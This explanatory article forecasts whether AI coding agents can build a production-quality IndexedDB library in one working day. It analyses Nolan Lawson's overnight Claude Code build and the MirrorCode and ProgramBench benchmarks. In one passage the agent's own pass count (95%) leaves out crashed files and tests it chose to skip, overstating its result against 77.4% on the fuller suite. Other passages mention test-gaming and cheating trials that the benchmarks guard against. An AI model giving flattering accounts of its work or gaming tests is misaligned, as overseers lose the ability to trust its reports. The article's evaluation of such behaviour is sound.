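# Can AI coding agents write a production-quality database library in one working day? Evidence and forecasts

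## What exactly is being forecast?

The forecast is that an AI coding agent, given a goal and one working day, will write a new database library good enough to hold real users' data. The library has to be about as complex as IndexedDB, the database that comes with every major web browser. The agent also has to stay within a budget and leave a person little to repair. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code by itself, and a library is code that other programs call.

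The claim has six conditions: the library's complexity, its production quality, its independence from existing code, the working day, the cost limit and the limit on repair time. Each can be read loosely or strictly. Under some of the loose readings, an agent has already met the claim. *Building a browser API in one shot*, by the web developer Nolan Lawson, describes a working IndexedDB that an agent wrote in January 2026 between his bedtime and the end of breakfast.

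### Agents, sessions and loops

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes a coding agent when the software around it lets it open and change files, run commands and read their output. When told to build a library, the agent writes a file, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits the file. It can keep testing and editing without human supervision until it judges the task done.

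Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. AI companies bill by the token, so a token count can also be used to estimate cost. A session is one continuous exchange with the model. The University of Illinois' *Basic AI-assisted programming* explains that each reply becomes part of the model's input for the next prompt, so the input grows throughout a session. After some hours it contains old error messages, abandoned attempts and files that no longer matter, and the quality of the work drops. Lawson calls this "context rot."

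The usual remedy is an agent loop, a script that starts the agent, gives it a file of instructions and a file of progress notes, waits for the session to end and then starts a new one. Each new session has only the information in those files. Lawson used a 24-line version by the developer Matt Pocock. A human wrote those lines, so by a strict standard the agent didn't do everything itself, but they contain nothing about databases and would work for almost any project.

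### IndexedDB, in a small shop

IndexedDB is a way to store data inside the user's browser so that an application works online and offline, according to MDN's *IndexedDB key characteristics and basic terminology*, part of the standard online manual for web developers. For example, a shop that takes orders on a tablet at a market stall with bad reception can use it to keep the orders on the tablet until the connection comes back.

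The page first creates a database with an object store named "orders." An object store is a collection of records, each with a key and a value. Here the value is the order (number 1041, customer Ada, one teapot, $32) and the key is the order number. The browser keeps the records sorted by key.

Finding Ada's orders this way would mean reading every order, so the page also defines an index on the customer's name. The index is a second sorted list, in which the entry "Ada" points to 1041. The browser updates it whenever an order changes. To read Ada's orders, the page opens a cursor, which steps through the matching records one at a time, in order.

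All reads and writes happen inside transactions, which are groups of operations that succeed or fail together. When Ada buys the last teapot, the page records the order and lowers the stock count in one transaction. If the second step fails, the browser undoes the first.

### Why it is hard to build

The difficulty is in the underlying rules, which web pages depend on but most page authors never look up. These rules come from W3C's *Indexed Database API 3.0* (2026), the latest draft from the web's main standards body.

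The shop's order numbers are numeric keys, but IndexedDB also accepts dates, strings, raw bytes and arrays as keys, and one object store can contain a mix of them. W3C defines a single order for all keys, in which numbers come first, followed by dates, strings, bytes and arrays. Arrays can contain other arrays, so the comparison has to work at any depth. If the shop uses numbers for some orders and strings for others, the number 9 comes before the number 10, but the string "10" comes before the string "9", and both strings come after every number.

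Builders rarely write the storage layer from scratch. According to Lawson, Firefox and WebKit (the engine in Safari) both build IndexedDB on top of SQLite, a small and very widely used database. SQLite has no array or date type, so the builder has to translate every key into a form that SQLite will sort in the order W3C specifies. A mistake in that translation can make a search for March's orders miss a few without producing an error message.

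Cursors are hard to get right when the data changes during iteration. Suppose the page steps through Ada's orders and deletes the canceled ones as it goes. A cursor that stored its place as "third record" would skip an order after each deletion. Under W3C's rules, the cursor instead stores the key of the last record it returned and moves to the next higher key. In an index, all of Ada's orders have the same key, "Ada," so the cursor must also store the order number.

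In many databases the programmer commits a transaction explicitly, but in IndexedDB the browser normally commits it automatically. According to MDN's *IDBTransaction*, a transaction is active during the task that creates it and whenever the page's code is handling the result of one of its requests. A new request made at any other time fails. The browser commits the transaction once all its requests have finished and the page's code has made no new ones.

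So if the shop's page records an order, waits for the card company's server to reply and only then tries to lower the stock count, the transaction has already closed and the second write fails. Anyone building IndexedDB has to reproduce this timing, because closing a transaction too early breaks correct pages and closing it too late delays other transactions. Transactions that write to the same store must also run in the order they were created. In MDN's example, a page creates two such transactions and sends the second one's request first. The second transaction must still run second, so its value is the one left in the store.

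Storing an order also means copying it, so that later changes to the original don't affect the stored version. MDN's *The structured clone algorithm* describes how the browser copies an object and everything inside it, keeping a map of what it has already visited. Without the map, the copy would never finish if an order pointed to a customer who pointed back to the order. Functions and page elements make the copy fail with an error. JavaScript also lets a property run code when something reads it, so copying can run the page's own code, which could try to use the database before the copy is done. W3C prevents this by making the transaction inactive until the copy is finished.

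Experienced browser engineers have got the timing of transactions wrong. A browser runs JavaScript one task at a time, and after each task it runs a queue of small follow-up jobs called microtasks. Bell (2016), then an editor of the specification, had to clarify that a transaction should go inactive only after the microtasks have run. In a WebKit bug report, an engineer investigating transactions that went inactive too soon found the line of code responsible and wrote that nobody had recorded why it was there.

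The specification also has gaps. Bertilson (2026), working on a new browser called Ladybird, tested a page that explicitly commits a transaction and then attempts another write. The write should fail, but it did not fail in Ladybird, which follows the specification's steps closely. This happened because one procedure marks the transaction as committing, and a clean-up procedure immediately afterwards changes that to inactive. Both procedures still work that way in the draft of October 30, 2026, so an agent that followed them exactly would reproduce the bug.

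Browser makers check this sort of behavior with the Web Platform Tests, a shared conformance suite. A conformance suite is a set of tests that show whether an implementation behaves as its specification requires.

### Six conditions, two readings each

No published wager or market seems to use exactly these six conditions, so the table is a working definition, with numbers included to make the readings concrete.

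| Condition | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The main parts of IndexedDB work: object stores, keys, indexes, cursors, transactions | The whole specification, odd cases included, or an equally hard database that has no public test suite |
| Production quality | The library passes most of a conformance suite | It is also correct beyond the tests, safe through crashes, fast enough, secure and maintainable |
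| Independence | The agent pasted in no existing implementation | The agent had no internet and no original source, and did not reproduce code from its training data |
| One working day | Eight hours of human attention, however long the agent runs | Eight hours on the clock from goal to finished library |
| Cost | No more than human developers would charge for the same work | A fixed sum set in advance, such as one engineer's pay for a day |
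| Repair time | A competent person can fix what is wrong within a week | An hour or two, or nothing |

Production quality is the vaguest of the six, and people who ship software disagree about what it requires. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, thinks production code from an AI "should have a higher bar than if it was written by a human." In the same remark, which Willison (2026) reposted, he lists what Anthropic uses to meet that bar, including automated security reviews and daily runs of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input to try to break it. But a standard strict enough to rule out any loss of a completed transaction would exclude even Firefox. Firefox used to report a transaction complete only when the data was safely on disk. Since version 40, MDN notes, it has reported completion after handing the data to the operating system, so a power cut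 at the wrong moment can lose the whole transaction.

Independence can also be defined too strictly. If using SQLite counts as copying, Firefox and Safari don't have independent implementations either. Allowing a general storage engine but forbidding existing IndexedDB code seems more sensible. The research organization Epoch AI enforces something close to the strict definition in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. It gives agents no access to the internet or the original code, and uses tests that they never see while they work. Those precautions can't remove what a model learned in training, which is a harder problem.

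"A working day" has a third meaning besides the two in the table, because AI researchers often measure a task by how long a skilled human would need for it. *2025 in AI predictions*, by jessicata, includes a forecast by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. This could mean eight hours of running time or work that would take a person eight hours, which is a very different achievement. Nobody writes IndexedDB by hand in a day, so an agent that finishes it by evening has done a task far longer than eight hours in the human-time sense.

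For cost, the loose reading follows Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), which assumes a budget of roughly what a human would cost for the same work. That budget is generous, because if the work would take a human months, the agent may spend months of salary in a day. The other conditions have to be set before repair time, because repair time depends on the quality the library has to reach.

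### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. The closest published wager was agreed on December 30, 2024, between Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. One task is to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or by talking with a non-expert. Gluing existing libraries together doesn't count. As a guide, the two suggest that a reasonable budget per task is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

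The bet's "bug-free" requirement is stricter than the six conditions here, and no real database meets it. The bet's budget is far looser, and the AI has no time limit except the deadline for the whole bet.

*In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, tries to put the same task in a form that can be judged. It calls "bug-free" silly and untestable, and instead requires no more bugs than a human's version would have. It also drops the ban on gluing libraries together, describing Marcus's meaning as unclear, and accepts code that relies on libraries no more than human programmers normally do. Both changes make the question easier to settle and a yes more likely.

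A second market shows how much criteria can change. Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able* (2024) is about writing a sophisticated 2,000-line program. Its original requirements included a database, concurrent threads and several cutting-edge AI models, one of them less than 30 days old. An amendment dated December 28, 2024 cut the minimum to 500 lines, though the title still said 2,000. Later amendments banned prompts that a person had refined by trial and error. At one point traders put the chance of a yes at 12%. The side conditions probably explain a good part of that low estimate, because a model could be able to write 2,000 lines and still fail the 30-day rule.

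Sometimes the criteria are not clear enough to settle a forecast. *When will a free and public AI be able to write working* (LordNPython, 2023), a Metaculus question about programs of 50,000 lines or more, was annulled a year later without an answer. To settle his own market, *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, James Grugett gave an agent one feature to build. The agent succeeded, but he remarked that the result depended on what "small feature" meant. jessicata marked as false the 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon be writing 90 percent of the code, reasoning that lines of code were not the relevant measure. A reader replied that Amodei probably meant lines of code.

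### Base rates and joint conditions

A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in comparable cases. If agents had completed 6 of 20 similar projects, the base rate would be 30%, and the forecaster would then adjust for how this project differs from those. Most of the disagreement is about which cases are similar. Redwood Research treats tasks whose results are easy to verify as a separate class, because an agent can keep trying until the checks pass. IndexedDB's everyday behavior belongs in that class because a conformance suite can check it. It is much harder to verify whether another programmer could maintain the code in two years, so a success rate on easily verified tasks is weak evidence about maintainability.

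The six conditions also have to hold together, and this pulls the probability down faster than people tend to expect. Suppose the forecaster settles complexity by naming IndexedDB itself as the task, which leaves five conditions, and gives each an 80% chance. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. At 90% each the figure is still only 59%.

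The conditions aren't independent, though, because a more capable agent is more likely to meet all of them. Suppose there is a 70% chance that agents are strong and meet each condition 95% of the time, and a 30% chance that they are weaker and meet each one 45% of the time. Each condition alone still has an 80% chance of being met (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80), but the chance of meeting all five is 0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵, or about 55%. If the conditions always held or failed together, that chance would be 80%.

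Estimating the probability of each condition in order, given that the earlier ones hold, is safer than multiplying five separate guesses. For example, if the library is production quality as delivered, it needs no repair, so the condition on repair time adds no further risk. The deadline and budget, by contrast, can conflict with quality. An agent that keeps testing past midnight may well produce a safer database, but it misses the strict deadline and spends more tokens.

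## What happened when an agent was asked to build IndexedDB?

Lawson got the idea from two simple browser engines that other people had built with AI. He was surprised that neither project had relied mainly on the Web Platform Tests, because he thinks language models work best with a clear specification and tests to pass. He didn't have the patience or money to build a whole browser that way, so he picked IndexedDB, a part he knew well.

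Lawson knew IndexedDB unusually well. He had worked on PouchDB, a database for web applications, and on *fake-indexeddb*, an open-source, in-memory version of IndexedDB that developers use mainly for testing. He had spent a lot of time on *fake-indexeddb* over the previous year, without using AI. He had also contributed small changes to the IndexedDB specification. In August 2025 he invited someone else to merge a one-line change because he no longer worked for a W3C member (Lawson, 2025).

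### The prompt and the night

Lawson created a code repository containing the specification and the Web Platform Tests. He then asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, one of the newest models at the time, to plan the project before writing any code. The goal was to implement IndexedDB in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Apart from development tools, the agent could use only one outside package, which provided access to SQLite. The project would be complete when 90% of the IndexedDB tests passed.

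Some of the prompt's 15 stipulations ruled out shortcuts. The agent had to run the tests unmodified, so that it couldn't pass a test by editing it. The 90% referred to individual tests, not test files. For speed, the agent had to use SQLite's own features instead of imitating them in JavaScript.

Other rules were meant to help each new session take over from the last. The agent had to begin by getting a single test to pass, with a toy database if necessary. After that, each task was to be one test, or maybe two, and never a whole feature such as cursors. The agent also kept a list of which tests passed, failed or timed out, with notes on the tricky ones, so that a new session could choose its next task without rerunning the whole suite.

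Lawson fed the plan into the agent loop and switched off the permission requests that Claude Code normally makes before it acts. He ran everything in an isolated environment called a container to protect the rest of his computer from mistakes, then went to bed.

The loop ran overnight, but not quite unattended. Claude Code kept stopping with an error that Lawson took to be a bug in the tool, and each time he had to restart the script. He says this was the hardest part of the project. Restarting the script took no knowledge of databases, and a slightly longer script could probably have done it for him.

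### Three pass rates for one build

The agent's own count was 1,208 passing tests out of 1,272, or 95%. Lawson got two lower figures when he checked it.

Nine of the test files had crashed. The agent's count left them out because a crashed file doesn't show how many tests it would have run. Lawson looked up the true total, 1,313, on the public results site for the Web Platform Tests and found that the agent's count had missed 41 tests. If all of those count as failures, the pass rate is 1,208 of 1,313, or 92%.

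The agent had also chosen which test files to target. It left out tests it considered unsuitable for Node.js and some that were large and difficult. The main example is the IDL harness, a set of checks generated from the specification's formal list of objects, methods and properties. To find out whether this selection had made the result look better, Lawson ran the code on fake-indexeddb's version of the suite, where it passed 1,279 of 1,653 tests (77.4%).

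All three figures are correct for what they count, but 77.4% is the one to compare with other implementations. It also casts some doubt on whether the agent met its target. Lawson asked for 90% of the IndexedDB tests, which would be 1,488 of the 1,653, about 200 more than the code passed. He accepted in the prompt that some tests might be impossible outside a browser, so the agent had a good reason to skip those. It had less reason to skip the IDL harness, which fake-indexeddb runs in Node.js.

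| Implementation | Tests passed, of 1,653 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,651 | 99.9% |
| Firefox | 1,498 | 90.6% |
| Safari | 1,497 | 90.6% |
| Ladybird | 1,426 | 86.3% |
| fake-indexeddb | 1,369 | 82.8% |
| Lawson's agent | 1,279 | 77.4% |

The browser figures come from *fake-indexeddb*'s documentation and date from November 7, 2025. To make the comparison fair, the project leaves out some tests that don't apply to Node.js, such as those for web workers (background threads in a web page).

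A low score in this table can reflect missing features as well as bugs. Bienner (2026), in *Intent to ship*, announced that Firefox 153 would add getAllRecords, a faster way to read many records at once. Chrome already had it when the table was made, but the listed versions of Firefox and Safari came out before those browsers shipped it, so some of their failures are probably tests of this feature.

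fake-indexeddb is about ten years old and has had 15 contributors, so finishing five percentage points behind it after one night is a strong result. Lawson thinks that an implementation largely works from roughly 40% upward, because so many of the tests cover rare cases. The fake-indexeddb documentation gives the same 40%. Lawson contributes to that project, so this may be one opinion and not two, and neither source backs it with a measurement.

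### What the failing tests covered

A pass rate weights every test equally, although some failures could damage a user's data and others would never affect anyone. The IDL harness, for example, checks whether a property shows up when a program lists an object's properties. A failure there would almost certainly make no difference to the market-stall shop from the previous section.

Other tests exist because of one browser's design. One test on Searchfox, a site for searching Firefox's source code, covers cursors that load several records in advance. If the page changes the data in the meantime, the browser has to discard the copies it has loaded. The test targets an edge case in Firefox's own loading method. An implementation that never loads records in advance can't make the mistake of using outdated copies, so passing the test is weak evidence of its quality.

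Lawson counted 88 tests that fake-indexeddb passes and the agent's code fails. Most of them concern these areas:

- copying stored values, including blobs, which are file-like objects such as images
- the properties of cursor objects
- the errors that the database should raise for invalid keys

A correct database refuses invalid keys, such as a block of bytes that the page has handed over to another part of the program and can no longer read. Such keys will rarely come up in practice, but the database copies data every time the shop saves an order. If the shop attached a photo to an order, a fault in copying blobs could make the save fail or make the database later return something different from what was saved. Lawson doesn't say how serious these failures are. Anyone who wanted to use the code with real data would need to look at them first.

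The agent's code also passes 30 tests that fake-indexeddb fails, mostly from the IDL harness. The agent had left the harness out of its target and so hadn't been working through those tests one by one. Passing them suggests that the code generalizes but doesn't prove it, because the test files were in the repository and the agent could have read them.

The counts don't quite add up. If one implementation passes 88 tests that the other fails, and fails 30 that the other passes, their totals should differ by 58, but the totals in the table differ by 90. Lawson doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps some tests never finished and so appear in neither list.

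### What Lawson found in the code

The agent wrote 4,395 lines of code, not counting tests. Much of it looked familiar to Lawson. File names such as IDBCursor and IDBFactory come from the specification, and fake-indexeddb uses them too. A JavaScript program receives an event when a database request finishes, and the agent wrote its own event system instead of using the one in Node.js. fake-indexeddb also has its own event system, and Lawson is sure that fake-indexeddb's code was in the model's training data.

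Other parts were different, including the transaction scheduler, which decides when each transaction runs. It looked nothing like fake-indexeddb's, and Lawson found it readable and sensibly designed. The scheduler has to follow awkward timing rules, so it would have been an obvious part to copy.

The agent also wrote its own code for copying values, using a Node.js function that turns them into bytes. It probably had to, because SQLite can't store JavaScript objects. Copying is easier in fake-indexeddb, which keeps the objects in memory and since version 5 has relied on the environment's built-in copying function. So the agent's failures are concentrated in a part where fake-indexeddb gave it no ready example to follow. This could be because it relied on remembered code elsewhere, or simply because copying to disk is harder.

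IndexedDBShim, an older package listed on npm trends' *IndexedDB Polyfill*, already ran IndexedDB on top of SQLite in Node.js. Lawson thinks the agent's design is better because it puts all the SQLite commands in one file, whereas IndexedDBShim mixes them with the rest of its code.

Lawson's one complaint about style was that the agent left out almost all references to the specification. Browser engineers often quote the specification in comments beside the code so that a reader can check one against the other. For example, a comment in the IndexedDB code of Servo, an experimental browser engine, links to the specification's passage on requests to open a database. Lawson suspects that the agent relied entirely on the tests. The missing references make it harder for a later programmer to tell whether an odd line of code is there because the specification requires it or because it happened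 to make a test pass.

### Speed and cost

Lawson ran fake-indexeddb's tests three times with each library, and the median time was 125.5 seconds with the agent's code and 49.2 seconds with fake-indexeddb itself. The agent's code took about 2.5 times as long, but it was writing to a SQLite database while fake-indexeddb only used memory. Lawson also suspects that the agent's code is slower because it schedules its work with JavaScript's ordinary timer, while fake-indexeddb uses a much faster method. If he is right, the fix might be small. The tests use many tiny databases, so these timings don't show how the library would handle a database of a million orders.

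Lawson put the cost at $7. The project used about 20% of his weekly allowance on a $100-a-month subscription. A week of that subscription costs about $23, and 20% of that is less than $5, so his figure is on the high side. The same tokens could cost much more at list prices, and Lawson doesn't dispute the common view that AI companies subsidize these subscriptions. His figure also excludes the time he spent writing the prompt, restarting the loop and reviewing the code.

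### Scoring the build

The table applies the two readings from the previous section to Lawson's build.

| Condition | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Met | Missed: 374 of 1,653 tests fail |
| Production quality | Met | Missed on correctness; untested for crashes, security and maintenance |
| Independence | Probably met | Probably missed: the agent seems to have had internet access |
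| One working day | Met | Probably met |
| Cost | Met | Met in effect: no limit set in advance, but $7 is far below a day's pay |
| Repair time | Untested | Untested |

SQLite, the storage engine, handled much of the complexity. It stores the records on disk, keeps them sorted and can undo a half-finished change. The agent wrote everything between SQLite and the web page, including most of what makes IndexedDB peculiar. Professional browser teams divide the work the same way. Stade (2026) announced in *Web-Facing Change PSA* that Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, was also moving IndexedDB onto SQLite. The build is therefore a fair test of writing IndexedDB but gives only weak evidence about whether an agent could write a database from scratch.

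Stade's announcement also shows how browser engineers release this kind of code. They switched to SQLite first in private browsing, where the data disappears afterward, and then for newly created databases. Moving people's existing data comes last. They fuzz-tested both the old and new versions, and still warned web developers about unintended breakage. Servo, whose IndexedDB code also uses SQLite, was more cautious, and in April 2026 had only just turned IndexedDB on in its experimental mode. Lawson's build had no comparable testing or staged release, and he never claimed it was ready for users.

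People Lawson talks to online have raised the same doubt. In *Posts Tagged ‘AI’*, a page that collects his essays, he describes two common replies. Some people ask whether the Web Platform Tests really represent a working browser. He answers that they do, because browser makers rely on them to make their products behave alike. Others ask whether the code is maintainable and free of bugs, which he compares to meeting a talking dog that sings the blues and complaining that the second verse was off-key. It's reasonable of him to ask for some amazement, but the second question is the important one for this forecast, and his experiment doesn't answer it.

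In a later essay on the same page, Lawson writes that if an agent got close to 100% on this suite, he could be reasonably certain that the implementation had no bugs, because browser makers have spent years adding a test for every odd bug they found. He says most companies have nothing like it for their own code. Willison made a similar point in January 2026, when he called conformance suites the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI. The build scored 77.4%, well below the level where Lawson's argument applies. If Lawson is right, an agent would probably do worse on an equally complex database without a public suite, which is one of the strict readings of complexity.

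It is harder to tell whether the agent wrote the code independently. Lawson found several parts that differ clearly from the implementations he knows, so wholesale copying is unlikely. But he read only some of the code and didn't run a systematic comparison. The prompt also let the agent install any tool it needed, which implies an internet connection, and agents do look at other people's code online. In *The AI cost of JavaScript frameworks*, Lawson reports that he later asked Claude Opus 5.5 to build an app with a framework (a ready-made base for web applications) it didn't know well, and it downloaded the framework's source code or read a compiled copy. He doesn't report similar behavior in the IndexedDB build, but he doesn't mention checking for it either.

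Whether the agent finished within one working day depends on whether downtime counts. It worked for a few hours. The time from Lawson's bedtime to the end of his breakfast was probably longer than eight hours, but that includes the periods when the loop had crashed.

Lawson's expertise probably also helped. A novice would be unlikely to know to run each test in its own process, which avoids a quirk that makes JavaScript fail to recognize an array created in another context. But nearly all his advice was about running tests and dividing up the work. He didn't explain how to sort keys or when to close a transaction, so the agent had to get that from the specification, the tests or its training.

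The repair time is unknown because nobody has repaired the code. Lawson made the repository public but didn't release the library as a package for other developers to install. He writes that five years earlier he would have done so and accepted improvements from others, but that now anyone can get a better version by asking an agent twice instead of once. That may be true for hobby projects. But because he didn't release a package, no users have reported bugs, which is how developers usually find problems that the tests don't cover.

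### A single run

Lawson ran the experiment only once, so it shows that Opus 4.5 could do this but not how often it would succeed. His framework benchmark gives some idea of how much results vary by chance. Opus 5.5 built the same small Pokémon catalog five times with each of 12 setups, and 58 of the 60 runs produced an app that he could measure. The two failures both used the Angular framework and produced apps that refused connections from other machines, although the instructions said that the app would sit behind another server. The five Angular runs took between 10 and 24 minutes, and the most expensive one cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Lawson attributes some of this variation to agents wasting tokens on tangents. The catalog apps were mostly between 1,300 and 2,000 lines long, so a library of more than 4,000 lines, written over several hours, gives an agent more chances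 to go wrong.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the IndexedDB build with a later model, although Anthropic has released several since. No browser or database engineer seems to have published an independent review of the code. Kyle Pflug, who worked with Lawson on Microsoft's Edge browser, replied under the post, but he wrote about how it feels to build with AI, not the library's quality.

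The closest thing to a repeat of Lawson's build is part of *we (web engine)*, a project in which the developer behind pierrelf.com is using Claude to build a browser engine from scratch, without outside libraries. The plan for its database, *IndexedDB basic subset*, covers much less of the specification than Lawson's build and doesn't mention the Web Platform Tests. But it is harder in two ways, because the agent has to write the storage itself instead of using SQLite, and the data has to survive a simulated browser restart, which Lawson's prompt didn't require. The task was still marked as open, and the developer had posted no results.

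## How often do agents succeed at building whole programs from scratch?

From-scratch benchmarks can measure how often agents succeed, which Lawson's single run couldn't. Each benchmark has agents write many different programs, starting each one from an empty or nearly empty folder, and then tests the results. The target is usually an existing program, so the new program is correct if it does whatever the old one does.

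Benchmarks for building whole programs differ mainly in how much the agent can see before it starts, according to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), one of the newer ones. In Commit0, an early example, the agent gets the skeleton of a Python library, with names and inputs for every function but no working code, and must fill it in. Other benchmarks supply a full written description and an empty folder. In a third group, the agent gets a manual and a finished program that it can run but whose code it can't read. To rebuild a calculator this way, it might enter 7 ÷ 0, note the exact error message and write code that prints the same one.

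Researchers hide some or all of the tests from the agent and use them only for scoring. An agent that could see every test could write a program that looks up the expected answer for each tested input, which would score 100% but be useless. Researchers also withhold the original source code, and usually cut off internet access so that the agent can't download it.

### High pass rates, few full solves

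A full solve means that a program passes every test. Full solves can be rare even when the average pass rate is very high.

Suppose a database has to follow 50 rules about things like sorting keys and closing transactions, and 20 tests check each rule, for 1,000 tests in all. An agent gets each rule right 98% of the time, and a mistake about a rule makes all 20 of its tests fail. On average the agent passes 98% of the tests. But a full solve requires all 50 rules to be right, and the chance of that is

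0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

About 64 attempts in 100 would fail, and nearly nine in ten of those failures would still score 96% or more. If the agent got each rule right 95% of the time, its average score would drop by only three points, but its full-solve rate would drop to about 8%.

The formula treats mistakes as independent, but an agent that misunderstands one rule often misunderstands a related one too. Mistakes then cluster in fewer attempts, which leaves more attempts with none. Suppose one agent builds nine perfect programs and hands in nothing for the tenth, while another passes 90% of the tests on each of the ten. Both average 90%, but only the first has any full solves.

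It would be odd to require an IndexedDB library to pass every test, because even Chrome fails some of the tests Lawson used for comparison. Benchmark creators can require a perfect score because they take the correct answers from the original program, which therefore passes every test.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI developed *MirrorCode* with the AI evaluation group METR to find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own. Its 25 target programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters (programs that run code in some language) and compression software.

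The agent gets a copy of the original program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation and some example tests. It has no internet access, so it can't use other people's libraries. It can run the visible tests on its own code and see its score as often as it likes without ending the session. Epoch AI keeps 34% of the tests hidden on average. The new program counts as a solve only if it passes every test, visible and hidden, by printing exactly the same text as the original, including error messages.

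Epoch also tried to stop agents from scoring well by cheating. It scores the agent's code in a separate environment without the original program, so code that just passes every command to the original would fail. In one trial, the researchers told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded against the current version.

The best-known result is for gotree, a program for working with evolutionary trees that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch reports in a footnote that even the best rebuilt versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, an edge case in a little-used command for editing dates, so none of them counts as a solve by Epoch's definition. I doubt many gotree users would notice, but a database with the same score might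 lose a customer's order.

The run also took longer than an eight-hour working day, so it fits only the loose reading of that condition.

When Epoch launched MirrorCode in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, such as one that generates ID numbers, but none solved any of the largest. Unsuccessful runs typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

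Agents failed to build the largest programs even with more time and money. One agent worked on such a program for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. That run presumably failed, since no model solved a large program at launch.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes a higher figure from the MirrorCode paper. At least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs (68%), and four more programs, which must include gotree, had a run above 99%. The best model's solve rate was lower, at 56%, because the 68% counts every program that any model solved in any run. For a forecast about a single attempt, 56% is the better guide. A team that can make several attempts might do better, but only if it has tests good enough to identify which attempt to keep.

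The size of the original program is a poor guide to how hard it is to rebuild. The same newsletter lists qsv_select at 87,000 lines, more than five times as many as gotree, but it only selects and reorders columns in a table. Presumably most of those lines belong to the larger toolkit it comes from.

Newer scores on Epoch's public leaderboard aren't comparable with the original 56% because Epoch has since changed the test. It now excludes the ten small programs, and agents must write each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Epoch also now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, whereas most attempts at launch had 1 billion tokens and no time limit.

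A reader's comment under Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argues that even 56% overstates the models' ability, because most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, which an agent can build one small piece at a time. This description seems fair for gotree, which has dozens of commands, but less so for an interpreter. It would fit IndexedDB poorly, since what a cursor returns there can depend on the key order, an index and the state of a transaction all at once. However, Lawson's agent could leave the storage to SQLite, while MirrorCode's rules would have required it to write that part as well.

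### ProgramBench

A month before MirrorCode's launch, another team published a similar benchmark, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild. Opus 4.7 solved none of them. The original programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. The agent gets the documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read. It has six hours and no internet access, and it can't see any of the tests.

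People quote three different percentages from this benchmark:

- "Resolved" is the share of the 200 programs for which the agent's version passes every test, with no sign of cheating.
- "Almost resolved" is the share for which it passes at least 95% of the tests.
- "Tests passed" is the share of individual tests that a version passes, which gives credit for partial work.

All nine models resolved 0%. Opus 4.7 had the most near misses, with 3.0% almost resolved, or six programs.

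No model resolved any of the 200 programs, which include two databases, SQLite and DuckDB. The paper lists the video tool FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter among the systems that remained out of reach, but it doesn't single out the databases. Rebuilding SQLite would be a much bigger job than implementing IndexedDB. SQLite has about 75,000 lines by the paper's count, while Lawson's agent wrote fewer than 4,400 to implement IndexedDB on top of it.

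*The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reported the first full solve on May 12, six days after the date on the paper that had reported none. GPT-5.5 solved the task at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python.

Scores for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, show how confusing the percentages can be. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that ranks models, put it first on ProgramBench in September with 87.6% but didn't define the figure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the testing company's page for the model, lists a score of 7.00%, plus or minus 1.81. This appears to be a ProgramBench result, because 14 full solves in 200 tasks would give exactly that margin of error. The two scores could both be correct if 87.6% is the share of tests passed and 7.00% is the share of programs finished.

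Even the 7% may not reflect what Fable 5.1 can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the previous version, Fable 5, had a "fallback rate" of 100% on ProgramBench. Anthropic's safeguards refused prompts or sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8. If Fable 5.1 has the same problem, its score partly reflects the work of another model.

### Why the same model scored 56% and 0%

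Differences between the programs probably explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks, but the agents also worked under very different conditions. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 for gotree. Across all nine models on ProgramBench, agents submitted their work voluntarily, rather than running out of time, in 98.1% of runs. The agent using GPT 5.4 called the model an average of 16 times per program, which is very few for rebuilding thousands of lines of code.

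In MirrorCode, agents can run visible tests, which can show that a program is unfinished. ProgramBench agents had to devise their own checks by comparing their program with the original. Spending more didn't help much by itself, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per program and only 1.6% of its programs were "almost resolved".

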